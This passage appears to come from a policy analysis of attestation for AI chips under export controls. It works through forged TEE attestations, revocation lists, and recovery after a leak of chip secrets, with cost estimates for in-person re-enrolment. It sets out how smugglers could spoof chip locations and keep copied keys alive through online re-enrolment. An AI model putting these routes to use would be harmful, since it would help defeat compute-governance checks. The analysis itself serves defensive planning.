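Revocation also depends on verifiers using an up-to-date revocation list. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. In a forum notice, Intel's SGX and TDX services team asked verifiers to download a list issued after 9 November, which should make the fakes fail verification. The sample checking tool that came with the bot used a saved copy of the old list, so it kept accepting the fakes.

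### A breach of 200,000 chips

A manufacturer's recovery options depend on what the thief did not get. The table assumes that the hardware can create a new key if it needs one.

| What the thief has | What is still secret | Can the manufacturer recover remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| The CA's signing key | Every device key | Yes, with a new CA and a reliable list of public keys |
| Device keys for one firmware version | The permanent secrets they came from | Yes, with new firmware and new certificates |
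| Permanent secrets, for chips with delivery keys | The delivery keys | Yes, by relying on the delivery keys alone |
| Permanent secrets, for chips without delivery keys | Nothing useful | No |

Suppose a manufacturer learns that someone copied the permanent secrets of 200,000 chips, which is 20 days' output for a plant making 10,000 a day. None of the chips has a delivery key. Smugglers have taken 1,000 of them to China, and computers elsewhere are answering attestation requests in their place, but nobody knows which 1,000 chips were smuggled.

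The manufacturer could revoke all 200,000 certificates. This would stop the false replies, but 199,000 legitimate chips, worth about $7.5 billion at the price in the Russian deal, would also lose their certificates. If the certificates served only for location checks, those chips would still work, but their owners could no longer show where the chips were. If the chips needed licences, they might stop working. The smuggled chips would keep running unless they needed licences too. The manufacturer and its customers would therefore press the authority to delay. Google usually delays revoking leaked keys when it can safely give the affected phones new ones.

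Online re-enrolment could let false identities survive a breach. Each chip would generate a new key and prove its identity by signing the request with its old one. Legitimate chips could all do this within days, but so could the smugglers' computers, using copied keys. All 1,000 false identities would then have new certificates with no trace of the breach. The process would expose a copy only if the real chip also tried to enrol, and the smugglers would keep the real chips offline.

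RSA dealt with a similar problem by offering customers replacement tokens. Replacing 200,000 AI chips at about $37,500 each would be too expensive, so someone would have to visit the chips in person.

At eight chips per server, the fleet has 25,000 servers. If one team can check and enrol 50 servers a day, the work takes 500 team-days, so ten teams could finish in ten working weeks. At an assumed $5,000 per team-day, the total is $2.5 million, or $12.50 a chip. Even if travel and delays raised the cost tenfold, it would still be well under 1 per cent of the price of the chips. Finding enough trusted inspectors and getting permission to work in other countries would probably be harder than paying for them.

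The authority could get an early answer by sampling. The 1,000 missing chips would fill 125 servers, or 0.5 per cent of the total, so a random sample of 600 servers would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspecting the sample would take 12 team-days plus travel. If inspectors found a replica or an empty rack, they could then search the rest of that owner's servers.

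Inspectors would also need a new key to enrol. If a chip derives all its keys from the leaked secret and cannot add fresh random data, the thief can calculate any replacement key. The authority could instead attach a sealed security module to each server and check the module's location. But a smuggler might remove the chips and leave the module behind, so the seal would have to show whether anyone had opened the server, and inspectors would have to return to check it.

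Enrolling delivery keys when the chips first arrived would have taken about the same 500 team-days. The manufacturer would have to do this for every batch, whereas it would make emergency visits only after a breach. If breaches are rare, waiting uses less of the inspectors' time, but it helps only with breaches that someone discovers.

During the ten weeks of visits, the verifier could still accept the old keys from sites that inspectors had not reached, with a fixed end date for each site. Honest customers would then keep their attestation throughout. The smugglers could use their copies until their own end date, so the authority should start with the customers it trusts least.
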